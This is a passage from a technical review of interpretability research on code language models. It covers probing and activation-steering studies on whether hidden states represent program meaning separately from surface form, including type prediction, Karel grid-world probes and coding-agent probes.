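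These results don't transfer directly to the middle layers of Llama or Qwen, because Kapoor and Khan compared code with English descriptions and used the models' final vectors. A model's hidden states could also represent the fault in a direction that has little effect on cosine similarity. Still, the results show that a representation can be excellent for matching programs to problems even if it is poor for distinguishing their behaviour, so success at clone detection is not enough to show that a model represents code meaning independently of surface form.

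### Surface form remains alongside meaning

The middle layers are unlikely to discard surface form, despite the name "concept layers". A model needs a program's names to continue writing it, and each layer receives only the states from the layer below, so the names must pass through the middle layers too.

Diera and colleagues tested this with two probes on averaged hidden states. One predicted the tags that describe a problem's subject, and the other predicted the programming language. In CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, the tag probe performed best slightly past the middle of the network, while the language probe was nearly perfect at almost every layer, including the middle ones. The tags are coarse, though, and a faulty solution would have the same ones as a correct solution.

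This is compatible with the syntax probe's weak results in the middle layers. Yin and colleagues probed single tokens, while Diera and colleagues probed averages over tokens, which can reveal information that is hard to detect at any one token. If two languages differ by only 0.2 standard deviations at each token, and tokens vary independently, their averages over 100 tokens differ by 2 standard deviations of the average.

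Other results point to language-specific processing alongside shared representations. Yin and colleagues switched off 315 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that they identified as specific to Go. The share of Go problems the model solved within three attempts fell from 34.76% to 4.27%, while its Python score fell only from 46.34% to 44.51%. Switching off 315 randomly chosen neurons left the Go score at 32.93%. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) found that languages align closely in the intermediate layers, and that language-specific neurons are most concentrated near the bottom of the network, with a smaller peak about three quarters of the way up.

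Some attention heads, the parts of an attention block that carry information between tokens, serve several programming languages. In *Beyond Syntax* (2025), North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo looked for heads that link a variable to its declared type. In each of three models, they found heads that did this in every Python, Java and Go example they generated. The type precedes the name in Java (`int x`) but follows it in Python (`x: int`) and Go (`x int`), so a head could not make this link in all three languages by looking a fixed distance back.

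Probes trained to read a variable's type in one language also worked in the others, with accuracies of 0.72 to 1.00. Some of this accuracy may come from shared vocabulary, since `int` is a type name in all three languages. When North and colleagues disabled the shared heads, probes tested on a language they weren't trained on usually became much less accurate. But probes trained and tested on Java still scored 0.85 to 0.98. Those trained and tested on Go scored 0.85 and 0.91 in two models but only 0.40 in Llama 2, and those for Python fell to between 0.30 and 0.55. So at least for Java, the hidden states held language-specific type information as well as information shared between languages. North and colleagues don't report the effect of disabling other heads, so some of the lost accuracy may come from general damage to the model.

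The best evidence that models can represent a program's meaning separately from its surface form comes from Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*. They gave models prompts that each described a programming task and ended with the same closing text. After a model had processed the prompt, they blocked its access to the description, so it had to write the program from what it had stored at the closing text. Then they edited the stored vectors. For example, to change a Python task from adding a number's digits to multiplying them, they added the average difference between the vectors for those two tasks in other languages.

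In four recent models, such an edit generally produced a program that passed its tests in the intended language, which should not happen if the stored vectors mixed task and language inseparably. Editing the language, or both at once, also worked. The same edits had no comparable effect in Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code. The experiment covered only four tasks, which Christensen and colleagues chose because the models could solve them without access to the description.

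The separation was imperfect. In one edit, a vector taken from Haskell prompts changed the strategy of a Java program to iteration. The result was valid Java, but its style was closer to Haskell than that of the loop the model wrote when asked directly.

The result also depends on which tokens' hidden states are compared. When Gemma-4-31B could see an example program, it copied it exactly in 39 of 40 trials. When its access to the example was blocked, it wrote a correct program in 31 of 40 trials but never an identical one. The closing text had preserved what the program did better than how it was written, while the exact wording was still available at the example's own tokens. Comparing only the closing text would have made the model look far less sensitive to surface form than it was.

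## Type prediction: using hidden-state differences to correct a misled model

Similarity between hidden states doesn't show that a model relies on what they have in common. Lucchetti and Guha (2025) tested for reliance by changing the hidden states directly, in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*. They took programs where a model predicted a variable's type correctly, and renamed variables or types, or deleted type annotations, until it got the type wrong. Then they averaged the difference between the model's hidden states for the original and edited programs, added that average to the model's hidden states, and checked whether it predicted the right type again.

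The hidden-state difference vector usually restored the correct type prediction when the edits had renamed types, but seldom when they had renamed variables. The model's later layers therefore respond to the vector, but these results provide little evidence that it encodes the program's meaning.

A variable's type is the kind of value it holds, such as a whole number, a string or a list. Types are only a coarse part of code meaning. The two summing functions and the version with the minus sign all take a list of numbers and return a number, so a model could represent every type perfectly and still not distinguish adding from subtracting.

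### Misleading the model

Python and TypeScript let programmers annotate some variables with types and leave others unannotated. In type prediction, a model must predict one missing annotation in a program. The prompts include the whole program, even the code after the gap, before the model answers, so the last token's hidden state can reflect how the program uses the variable.

The programs came from 5,382 Python projects and a large collection of TypeScript files that pass a type-checker. For each model, Lucchetti and Guha picked annotations that it predicted correctly, then applied these edits at random:

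- rename a function's argument
- delete a different type annotation
- rename a class or other type that the program defines
- give a built-in type a new name.

They asked the model again after each edit and stopped as soon as it answered wrongly. In one 70-line Python program, the missing annotation was `dict`, and renaming the argument `config` was enough:

```python
# Before: the model predicts dict
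def __init__(self, config: ?, producer=AvroProducer, ...):
    producer_config = get_producer_config(config)

# After: the model predicts Repository
def __init__(self, __tmp0: ?, producer=AvroProducer, ...):
    producer_config = get_producer_config(__tmp0)
```

Lucchetti and Guha call `Repository` a hallucination. It looks like a fragment of `RepositoryBackend`, the parent class named at the top of the program. In the lines the paper shows, the program only passes the argument to other functions, so the name `config` may have been the model's best evidence for `dict`.

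### Turning differences into a steering vector

To undo an edit exactly, one would add the state before the edit minus the state after it. For a new program that is already edited, the earlier state is unknown, so a single vector *v* has to serve for all programs. A natural choice is the *v* that brings the edited states as close as possible to the originals, on average over *n* pairs:

$$\min_v \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert h_i(\text{before}) - (h_i(\text{after}) + v)\rVert^2$$

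The solution is the mean difference, which is the formula Lucchetti and Guha use at each layer *l*:

$$v_l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_{l,i}(\text{before}) - h_{l,i}(\text{after})\right)$$

This steering vector is the average difference vector with its sign reversed. Adding it subtracts the constant offset that, on the most favourable reading, the clusters in TokDrift's t-SNE plot represent. Here is an invented case with three programs and two entries per state:

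| Before the edit | After the edit | Before minus after | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | (2, 3) | (2, −1) | (4, 3) |
| (1, 5) | (0, 5) | (1, 0) | (2, 5) |
| (3, 3) | (0, 2) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |

The mean of the third column is (2, 0), so steering adds 2 to the first entry of every edited state. No states return exactly to their original positions, but the average squared distance from those positions falls by 75%, which is the shared fraction defined earlier.

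Lucchetti and Guha took the states at the last token before the model's answer. That token is the same in both versions of a program, so everything in the steering vector, except any record of the token's position, came through attention to the rest of the program. This is an advantage over TokDrift's comparison, where the last tokens usually differ.

The researchers tested *v* on edited programs that they had not used to compute it. They added it to the last token's state at one layer, or at three or five adjacent layers, and let the model finish. Steering changes what later layers receive, so if the answer changes in a consistent way, those layers must be sensitive to that direction. A plot of difference vectors can't show this, because it would look the same whether or not later layers respond to them.

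### How often the right type returned

The most detailed figures come from an earlier version of the paper, Lucchetti and Guha (2024), which tested two sizes of StarCoderBase, an open code model. The table gives the accuracy of the smaller, one-billion-parameter model after steering at five neighbouring layers. Accuracy before steering is zero in every row because the test contains only programs the model got wrong.

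| Edits | Python programs: Python / TypeScript / random vector | TypeScript programs: TypeScript / Python / random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Rename variables | 0.24 / 0.24 / 0.17 | 0.29 / 0.20 / 0.26 |
| Rename types | 0.90 / 0.85 / 0.10 | 0.75 / 0.77 / 0.11 |
| Remove annotations | 0.48 / 0.38 / 0.20 | 0.41 / 0.36 / 0.31 |
| Rename types and variables | 0.56 / 0.38 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.55 / 0.09 |
| Rename types, remove annotations | 0.60 / 0.60 / 0.11 | 0.63 / 0.64 / 0.11 |
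| Rename variables, remove annotations | 0.39 / 0.26 / 0.18 | 0.30 / 0.36 / 0.22 |
| All edits | 0.36 / 0.27 / 0.16 | 0.51 / 0.34 / 0.11 |

A random vector corrects between 9 and 31% of the errors. Each program entered the test as soon as one more edit changed the model's answer from right to wrong, so many of these answers were probably close calls, and almost any disturbance will correct some of them. The random vector's correction rate is therefore a fairer baseline than zero.

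The result for renamed types is still very strong against that baseline, at 0.90 compared with 0.10 in Python. The result for renamed variables is weak. With 773 Python programs in that test, the gap of seven percentage points is probably real, but the three-point gap in TypeScript could easily be chance. The 7-billion-parameter model did better there, with 0.26 against 0.09, though steering still failed to correct about three quarters of its errors.

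The 2025 version extends the experiment to five models from four families, including Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B and Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B. Each test set has 100 programs, and no type is the right answer more than four times. Steering corrected 50–60% of the TypeScript errors, depending on the model, when all kinds of edit were allowed, and up to 80% when the edits only renamed types. Renaming types was also the easiest edit to correct in the 2024 version. Steering with a random vector again did much worse.

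Steering also worked better than showing the model two solved examples of edited programs. In the 2024 experiments, the smaller StarCoderBase matched the steered model after one pass of fine-tuning on programs with renamed types. That comparison covers only type renaming, the edit for which steering works best.

The vector had the most effect in the middle and later layers. The 2024 version used layers 10–14 of 24 in the smaller StarCoderBase and 19–23 of 42 in the larger one. Lucchetti and Guha suggest that the last token's state mainly represents that token in early layers, and only later becomes a prediction of what follows. Steering five layers usually beat steering one, especially for the harder edits. But the five additions accumulate, so the gain may come from a larger total change to the hidden states rather than from a mechanism spread over several layers.

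Vectors also transferred between languages. A TypeScript vector repaired 85% of the errors after type renaming in Python, nearly as many as a Python vector. Transfer was less reliable for other edits. On TypeScript programs with renamed variables, the Python vector scored 0.20, below the random vector's 0.26.

### Does steering engage a robust type mechanism?

Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have learned a robust mechanism for predicting types, and that misleading edits keep it from activating while steering reactivates it. Their best argument is that one fixed vector corrects errors across programs with many different correct types, such as `dict` and `str`, so the vector can't contain the answer. The model must derive the answer from the edited program, which means the information it needs is still available.

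That information need not be about how the program uses the variable. Renaming the class `Point` to `Type0` leaves the variable names unchanged, so a model that guesses types from those names can still do so, and steering might simply restore the guessing. Renaming the variables removes that clue, so the model has to rely on what the code does with the variable. Steering helps least after this edit, the opposite of what one would expect if the vector engaged a mechanism that doesn't depend on names.

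The results for programs with both kinds of renaming don't remove this problem. Steering repaired 56% of those errors in Python, but the edits came in random order and stopped at the first error, so a type renaming may have caused many of the errors. If each kind of renaming caused half of them, the repair rate would be 57%.

Some of the remaining failures may reflect the scoring rather than a lack of understanding, because only the original annotation counted as correct, although other types can also pass the type-checker. Lucchetti and Guha illustrate their edits with a function that adds an argument `x` to a point's coordinate. The expected type is `float`, but nothing in the program rules out `int`. Across 70 combinations of model, language and edit, steering worked less well where more of the answers marked wrong were type-correct (a correlation of −0.687). Most of these answers were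 imprecise, such as `any`, or `dict` where the programmer wrote `Config`.

The data also cannot show how often renaming misleads a model, because the researchers kept editing each program until the model failed and dropped programs where it never did. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) help offset this limitation in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*. From the same Python collection, they took 317 variables whose types follow from nearby code, such as a literal value or an arithmetic operation, and replaced each name with a placeholder or a real name that suggests a different type.

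In three models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy differed from that with the original names by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. So these models can often infer a type without the variable's name, and without steering, when the rest of the code determines it. They are larger than the models Lucchetti and Guha steered, and they chose from only 15 types. Still, the result suggests that many errors after variable renaming occur in programs where the name was important evidence of the type.

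The way programs are selected also mixes two differences in the steering vector. Before the edits, the programs are unaltered and the model answers correctly, while afterward they are altered and it answers wrongly. Most of the models had seen the original files in training, so the vector may partly represent the difference between familiar and odd code. The version of each program just before the final edit would make a better comparison. When several edits were needed, that version is usually already altered, but the model still answers correctly.

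### A task cue or the program's meaning

The 2024 version of the paper offers the more modest explanation that the edited program keeps the model from recognising that it should predict a type. The steering vector would then act as a cue to write a type, and the rest of the model would supply the type as it normally does. Solved examples helped less than steering, which is some evidence against this explanation, since examples should also make the task clear. But small models may make poor use of examples.

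Work on other tasks shows that average differences can act as cues. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) took hidden states for prompts with worked examples and subtracted those for prompts without them, in tasks such as forming plurals or naming a country's capital. Adding some of the resulting vectors to the model gave over 90% accuracy. But when Nadaf used the model's output step to convert the vectors into words, the result was an incoherent list. Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than answers.

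A successful vector can also be very unlike anything the model produces by itself. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) scrambled the worked examples in a prompt so that they no longer demonstrated the task, then used steering to restore the right answer. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the natural difference between the scrambled and correct prompts in a Qwen model, and 26 times as long in a Llama model. The effect nearly vanished when they shrank the vectors to natural size, and copying the hidden state from the correct prompt at the same single layer did almost nothing.

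Lucchetti and Guha's vector is a plain average of natural changes, so its length at any one layer is at most the average length of those changes. The size problem may therefore be much smaller for their method, though adding vectors at five layers could still produce an unnaturally large total change.

The experiment by Shih and colleagues shows more directly why a random vector is a weak control. In Qwen, the right steering vector had 54% of the effect of copying the correct states through all the remaining layers. A random vector of the same length had only 18%, but the vector for an entirely different task had over 60%. Most random directions don't correspond to anything the model represents, so outperforming one is weak evidence that the specific direction matters.

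Lucchetti and Guha (2024) describe their random vector as "randomly initialized". *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses a stricter control with five random vectors, each scaled to the length of the steering vector. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also requires that a vector for a competing concept push the answer the other way. For type prediction, one could compute a vector from pairs in which the model fails at another task, such as completing a function name, and check that this vector doesn't restore correct type predictions.

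Steering programs that the model already gets right would also be useful, because the test sets contain only errors and can't show whether steering breaks correct predictions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), steering a model towards correct code fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs but broke 14.66% of the right ones.

Even a vector that passes all these tests might carry only a preference about surface form, rather than information about code meaning. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) used the same averaging method to compute vectors that made code models favour a particular programming language or library. The vectors often had an effect even when the prompt contained the opposite instruction.

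Stronger evidence would come from changing what a hidden state represents and checking that the model's output changes accordingly. Shih and colleagues did this with a puzzle in which the model writes down its current position after every move. They edited the hidden state to represent a different position, without changing the text. In the two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the edited position in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after random edits. When they changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match, so the edit had supplied a position rather than a ready-made answer. Experiments on variable roles come closer to this test for code because they include edits that change behaviour.

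### TypeProbe: reading types under misleading names

Before anyone can edit a type in this way, they need to know whether hidden states represent it. Gorgone and Carcassi (2026), in *TypeProbe*, trained linear probes to find out, using generated programs in which names normally give no clue. Each program ends with a call to one of two functions, and only the types determine which. Here is a program of this kind:

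```python
def f_a(x):
    return x + 1

def f_b(xs):
    return len(xs)

n = 412
y = f_?(n)
```

The missing letter is `a`, because `n` is a number and `len` needs something like a list. Gorgone and Carcassi generated 90,000 programs each in Java, Python with type annotations and Python without them. The three sets contain the same programs, but with different random names and values. For the misleading test, they gave every variable and function a name that contains a wrong type, so `n` might become `var_str`.

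They read the hidden states of CodeLlama-7B and the smaller SantaCoder at the point where each model is about to fill the gap. One set of probes predicted the argument's type and another predicted the result's type, each from eight options: strings, Booleans, whole numbers, decimals, and lists of each. Each probe's score, called selectivity, is its accuracy minus that of a similar probe trained on random labels. The random-label probes performed at about chance, or 12.5%, so adding 12.5 to a score gives the approximate accuracy in per cent. The maximum score is 87.5.

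| Probe trained on → tested on | CodeLlama: ordinary / misleading names | SantaCoder: ordinary / misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| **Argument type** | | |
| Unannotated Python → same | 84 / 61 | 85 / 76 |
| Unannotated Python → Java | 47 / 28 | 73 / 53 |
| Java → unannotated Python | 73 / 39 | 64 / 53 |
| **Result type** | | |
| Unannotated Python → same | 44 / 32 | 40 / 32 |
| Unannotated Python → Java | 45 / 25 | 53 / 27 |
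| Java → unannotated Python | 4 / −4 | 15 / 2 |

The probes identified the argument's type almost perfectly in unannotated Python, and fairly well across languages. Misleading names lowered their accuracy but seldom eliminated it. In CodeLlama, accuracy within unannotated Python fell from about 97% to 74%. If the hidden states had encoded only the types in the names, the probes would have been wrong nearly every time, because every name contained a wrong type. This result is better evidence of partial independence from names than Lucchetti and Guha's variable-renaming result.

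But the argument's type can be visible in the surface form. In the example, `412` is written as a whole number, and a string would have quotation marks in either language. A probe could succeed even if the model only carried that clue forward to the gap. Lists are a harder test because their syntax differs between Java and Python.

The result type in unannotated Python is more interesting because the model has to combine the argument's type with what a function returns, but the scores there were only about half as high. Java programs declare the result's type before the variable, as in `int y`, so a probe trained on Java can succeed by reading the declaration. That would explain why probes trained on Java nearly failed on unannotated Python.

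A third set of probes predicted which of the two functions belongs in the gap. In unannotated Python, they were right about 62% of the time for CodeLlama and 54% for SantaCoder, compared with 50% for guessing. The argument's type was therefore easy to read from the models' hidden states, but linear probes showed little sign that the models had used it to choose the function. With annotations or in Java, the same probes were right over 90% of the time.

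The scores peaked around the middle of both networks, at layers 11–16 of 24 in SantaCoder and 14–18 of 32 in CodeLlama. These are roughly the layers where steering worked best in the smaller StarCoderBase. The match is encouraging, but even within one layer, the best direction for reading information can differ from the best direction for steering the model. Gorgone and Carcassi also point out that their probes do not show that the models use the information.

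Their programs would be well suited to testing that. One could edit the hidden state in the example so that it represents `n` as a list instead of a number, and see whether the model chooses `f_b`. One could then swap the bodies of the two functions and repeat the edit. If the model uses the type, it should switch to `f_a`, whereas a vector that only makes the letter `b` more likely would produce `f_b` both times.

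## Grid-world programs: checking whether the meaning lies in the model or in the probe

Gorgone and Carcassi's random-label control guards against a probe that memorises its examples, but a probe can also succeed by working out a program's meaning itself. If a hidden state only lists the program's instructions, a flexible enough probe could learn from its training labels what each instruction does and then compute the program's result. The meaning would then lie in the probe, because the model would have stored only the program's text.

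In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) designed a control to check whether the meaning lies in the model or in the probe. They gave a program's instructions different meanings and tested whether a new probe could recover the new results from the same hidden states. The new probes did worse than the original ones, which suggests that the model itself represents some of what its programs do. However, the evidence comes from a toy language, and later probing studies of ordinary code lack an equally strict check.

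### A model trained on robot programs

Jin and Rinard released the study in 2023 and presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2024. It uses a cut-down version of Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles and markers. Of its five instructions, `move` takes the robot one step forward unless an obstacle is in the way, `turnLeft` and `turnRight` turn it 90 degrees, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add and remove markers. This version has no loops or conditions, so each instruction produces exactly one new state of the grid.

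The training data comes from 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 instructions, each run on five random grids. Each training text shows the five starting grids with their final grids, followed by the program, but not the states in between. A 350-million-parameter model was trained from scratch to predict the next token of these texts. In testing, the model received five new pairs of starting and final grids and wrote a program, which counted as correct if it turned all five starting grids into the final ones.

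Accuracy stayed at about 10% for the first half of training, when the model's programs were very repetitive. At one point it generated nine `pickMarker` instructions for every request. In the third quarter the programs became much more varied and accuracy rose to 25%, then to 92.4% in the last quarter.

### Reading the states in between

While the model wrote a program, Jin and Rinard took its hidden state at each instruction and averaged it over all layers, so their results can't show which layers matter. They then used probes to predict three facts about the grid at that moment: the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

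The grid-world experiments used a linear probe and two more flexible ones, with one and two hidden layers. A linear probe can do little computation of its own, but it misses anything the model stores non-linearly. Many earlier studies of code models assumed that relations between tokens were stored linearly. Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) questioned this in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, after sorting the hidden states of token pairs into groups whose members shared a label. They usually needed more groups than there were labels, often about twice as many, although for several models on one task the numbers were equal. They concluded that the encoding was non-linear. A flexible probe avoids the linear assumption, but it is also more likely to compute the meaning itself instead of reading it from the model's hidden states.

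At the end of training, the linear probe scored 63.2%, and the two flexible probes scored 79.1% and 82.3%. Over the second half of training, the linear probe's score rose with the model's accuracy at writing programs (*R*² = 0.90). But scores were also sometimes high early in training, when the model wrote so few different programs that a probe could memorize their results.

Training programs had at least six instructions, so the model never saw the state after one to five instructions as a final grid and could not have recalled it as one from a training program that began the same way. The most flexible probe still identified the robot's direction 87 to 89% of the time at those points. Its accuracy for position fell from 93% after one instruction to 75% after five, as one would expect if small errors build up.

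### Giving the instructions new meanings

The control works as follows:

1. Keep the programs that the model wrote, and the hidden states from when it wrote them.
2. Assign different meanings to the instructions.
3. Run the same programs from the same starting grids under the new meanings, and note the robot's direction, position and obstacles after each instruction.
4. Train a new probe to predict these new states from the old hidden states.
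5. Compare its score with that of the original probe.

Jin and Rinard tried two sets of new meanings. One only swaps left and right turns. The other changes every instruction:

| Instruction | Left–right swap | Full change |
|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | turn left | move |
| `turnLeft` | turn right | turn right |
| `move` | move | turn left |
| `pickMarker` | pick up a marker | turn right |
| `putMarker` | put down a marker | turn left |

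Here are three programs of two instructions each, for a robot that starts facing north with no obstacles nearby:

| Program | Original meanings | Left–right swap | Full change |
|---|---|---|---|
| `turnRight`, `move` | one step east, facing east | one step west, facing west | one step north, facing west |
| `turnRight`, `turnRight` | at the start, facing south | at the start, facing south | two steps north, facing north |
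| `turnLeft`, `turnLeft` | at the start, facing south | at the start, facing south | at the start, facing south |

If the hidden state contains only the list of instructions, a probe has to learn the rules for what they mean, whether those are the original or the changed ones. Both sets should be about equally easy to learn, so the scores should be similar. If the hidden state instead contains only the robot's actual position and direction, it is the same for the last two programs. Under the full change, the robot walks two steps in one program and stays put in the other, so no probe can predict both results correctly from that hidden state, and the new probe must score lower.

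The left–right swap is a weaker test because the new path is a mirror image of the old one, at least until the robot meets an obstacle. A probe that can read the real position only has to reflect it to get the new one, so equal scores under the swap wouldn't show that the model stores only text.

These are the scores for the current state at the end of training, in per cent:

| Probe | Original meanings | Left–right swap | Full change |
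|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The new probes always did worse than the original ones, by about 2 to 6 points for the swap and 6 to 12 points for the full change. Early in training, when the original probes sometimes scored well for the wrong reason, the gap for the swap was close to zero, so the control detects that kind of false success.

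The gaps are modest, and the new probes still scored above 50%. Some of that accuracy comes from guessing, but the hidden states probably also contain a record of the instructions. The evidence that the model represents meaning is therefore the gap between the probes' scores rather than the 82.3% itself.

### Two flaws and a corrected version

In a follow-up, *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) found two flaws in their own control. First, the prompt contained the final grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original meanings, so a hidden state that merely copied this text would help the original probe more than the new one. Second, the full change makes the task harder because all five instructions now affect the robot's direction or position, including the two marker instructions, which originally affected neither. This added difficulty alone might explain a lower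 score.

The first flaw may explain most of the gap for the left–right swap. In an appendix to the first study, Jin and Rinard replaced the final grids with empty ones and fed the model the original random programs. The linear probe's gap for the swap shrank from 5.9 points to 0.4, while its gap for the full change was still 7.0. But the model had never seen such prompts in training, and that could also have weakened its representation of the robot.

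The follow-up sets out when a gap is trustworthy. Let *A*(*m*, *p*) be the score when the model learned from programs with meanings *m* and the probe is trained and tested on meanings *p*. The quantity of interest is how much the model's own training contributes to reading the original meanings:

$$A(\text{old}, \text{old}) - A(\text{new}, \text{old})$$

Measuring this would require training a second model on programs with the new meanings. The control instead keeps one model and changes the probe:

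$$A(\text{old}, \text{old}) - A(\text{old}, \text{new})$$

If *A*(old, new) is at least as large as *A*(new, old), the second difference can't exceed the first, so a positive gap means the model's training contributed. Swapping the meanings of two equally common instructions satisfies this condition, because the two languages then differ only in which name goes with which action.

The corrected experiment used random programs, replaced the final grid in the prompt with a copy of the starting grid, and rotated the meanings of `turnRight`, `turnLeft` and `move`, leaving the marker instructions unchanged. For states after 6 to 10 instructions, the flexible probes scored about 48% and 51%, with gaps of about 12 and 15 points. For states after fewer than 6 or more than 10 instructions, which the model had never seen as final grids, the scores were higher, at about 52% and 58%, but the gaps were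 only about 4 and 7 points. A higher probe score can therefore come with weaker evidence that the model, rather than the probe, interpreted the program.

Swapping only `move` and `turnLeft` gave nearly the same gaps, but swapping left and right gave a gap of about zero. Because a mirrored path is easy to work out from the real one, the near-zero gap doesn't show whether the meaning lies in the model or in the probe. The gaps for the other two changes are good evidence that the model represents part of the robot's state.

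The control is hard to apply outside a toy language. Karel's instructions are interchangeable labels in random programs, so swapping their meanings leaves an equally plausible language. In Python, one could run a program with the meanings of `+` and `-` swapped, but the operators occur with different frequencies and in different contexts, and a variable name like `total` suggests addition. The new meanings might be harder to learn for reasons unrelated to what the model represents.

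The language also allows almost no variation in surface form, because it has no variable names and each action can be written in only one way. Different programs can still have the same effect, such as two left turns and two right turns, and comparing their hidden states would test independence from surface form more directly. Jin and Rinard also didn't edit the represented position to see whether the model then wrote a different program, so their results don't show that the model uses that representation.

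### Checks on ordinary Python

Another way to keep the probe from computing the answer itself is to replace it with the model's own remaining layers. Chen, Guo and colleagues did this in *From Brewing into Resolution* (2026), using short Python programs whose answer is a single digit. They copied the last token's hidden state at a chosen layer into a second run, where the prompt contained the question but not the code. If the model still produced the right digit, its later layers could decode the answer from that state.

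In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a linear probe could read the answer an average of 10.7 layers before the remaining layers could decode it, a delay of more than a third of the network. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the answer is already in a form the model can use. The method may exaggerate the delay, because in a normal run the later layers can still use information from the code.

Chen and colleagues also compared loops with equivalent programs that wrote out each repetition. Probes could read the answer at similar layers for both forms, but the model's own layers more often failed to decode it from the written-out form. So rewriting a program without changing its meaning can affect how the model uses the information even when the probe's result is nearly unchanged. For a subset of programs that update two variables, copying the outputs of two late feed-forward blocks from the loop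 version into the run on the written-out version corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers, while copying them from a random program corrected none.

Probes on real code can also succeed by picking values that appear in the prompt. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, ran Python solutions from two standard benchmarks and probed four code models for a variable's final value. On cases the models got wrong, three of the probes were right 2.8 to 3.7 times as often as guessing from the whole list of possible values. But guessing among only the values in the prompt would be right about 31% of the time, and the probes were right only 0.9 to 1.2 times as often as that.

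The probes succeeded more clearly on programs in which the right value was absent from the prompt. In six models, they recovered it at 5.8 to 9.3 times the rate of the stricter baseline, again on cases the models got wrong. However, the probes never beat the scores the models gave to the possible answers, so the information was also available in the output.

### Coding agents

Probing has since moved from short programs to software projects. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, July 2026) examined models that read files, edit code and run tests over many steps. The two models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, made 22,714 attempts at 1,231 tasks from the benchmarks SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro, with a median of 52 steps per attempt.

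Linear probes read four properties of the program as it stood at each moment: whether it parsed or compiled, whether it passed all its tests, whether fewer tests failed than at the start, and whether a test that had passed now failed. Silva and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5. For passing all the tests, the results by layer were:

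| Model and benchmark | Layer 1 | 11 | 21 | 31 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna, Verified | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Qwen, Verified | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Laguna, Pro | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Qwen, Pro | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The probes worked best on the middle layers for all the properties that depend on tests, but the results for whether the program parsed were different. On Verified, where over 92% of the programs parsed, the probes barely beat chance. On Pro, Laguna's first layer already reached 0.76, close to its best result of 0.78. The model has done little processing by that layer, so the probe probably relied on something simple, such as the programming language.

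Silva and colleagues kept all attempts at one task on the same side of the split between training and test data. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.50. When each probe was tested on the benchmark it wasn't trained on, the best AUC for predicting whether an attempt passed all the tests was 0.77 on Pro and 0.78 on Verified for Qwen, and 0.65 and 0.67 for Laguna. The parsing probes fell to near chance in this cross-benchmark test.

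These checks show that the probes found a real pattern that isn't specific to one set of tasks, but not that the pattern is the program's behaviour. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, so a probe that relied on some other clue would also drop to 0.50. For instance, when an agent has just run the tests, its text contains the results, and a probe could rely on those.

The probe could also be using how far the agent has got. Before the first edit, the program can't have fewer failing tests than at the start, so every label for that property is negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all the hidden states come from before the first edit, and that the property holds for half of the rest. A probe that detected only whether the agent had edited anything would have an AUC of 0.83, close to the best real result for this property, 0.84. It would also transfer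 between benchmarks. Repeating the analysis on only the states after the first edit would remove this clue.

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict a property of the program several steps ahead. When the probes predicted whether the program would pass all the tests 25 steps later, Laguna's AUC fell from about 0.77 to 0.55 on Verified and from 0.82 to 0.65 on Pro. They interpret this as evidence that the model represents programs it has yet to write. But the median attempt had only two edits, so the program is often unchanged 10 steps later. Easy tasks are also more likely to end well, so a probe could predict success by detecting that a task is easy, without any information about future code.

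Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't show that the agents use the information, and leave steering to future work. It would also help to keep an agent's conversation fixed and change only what the program does, much as experiments on variable roles do by making small edits to ordinary code.

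## Variable roles: edits that change behaviour and edits that keep it

Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, compared edits that change what ordinary code does with edits that change only how it looks. They trained probes to recognise what a variable does, such as adding up values. They then either edited the code so that the variable no longer did this, or gave the variable a neutral name without changing its behaviour.

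The probes' scores usually fell when an edit changed a variable's behaviour, and renaming the variable made the probes only slightly less accurate. But most variables whose behaviour changed still scored high enough to keep their old label. The hidden states seem to contain some information about what a variable does, along with a lot of information about the kind of code around it.

### What a variable role is

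A role is a typical pattern in the values that a variable takes while a program runs. The variables set before this loop have three different roles:

```python
position = 0
total = 0
cheapest = prices[0]
for price in prices:
    position = position + 1
    total = total + price
    if price < cheapest:
        cheapest = price
```

If the prices are 5, 3 and 8, the variables take these values:

| Variable | Role | Value after each pass |
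|---|---|---|
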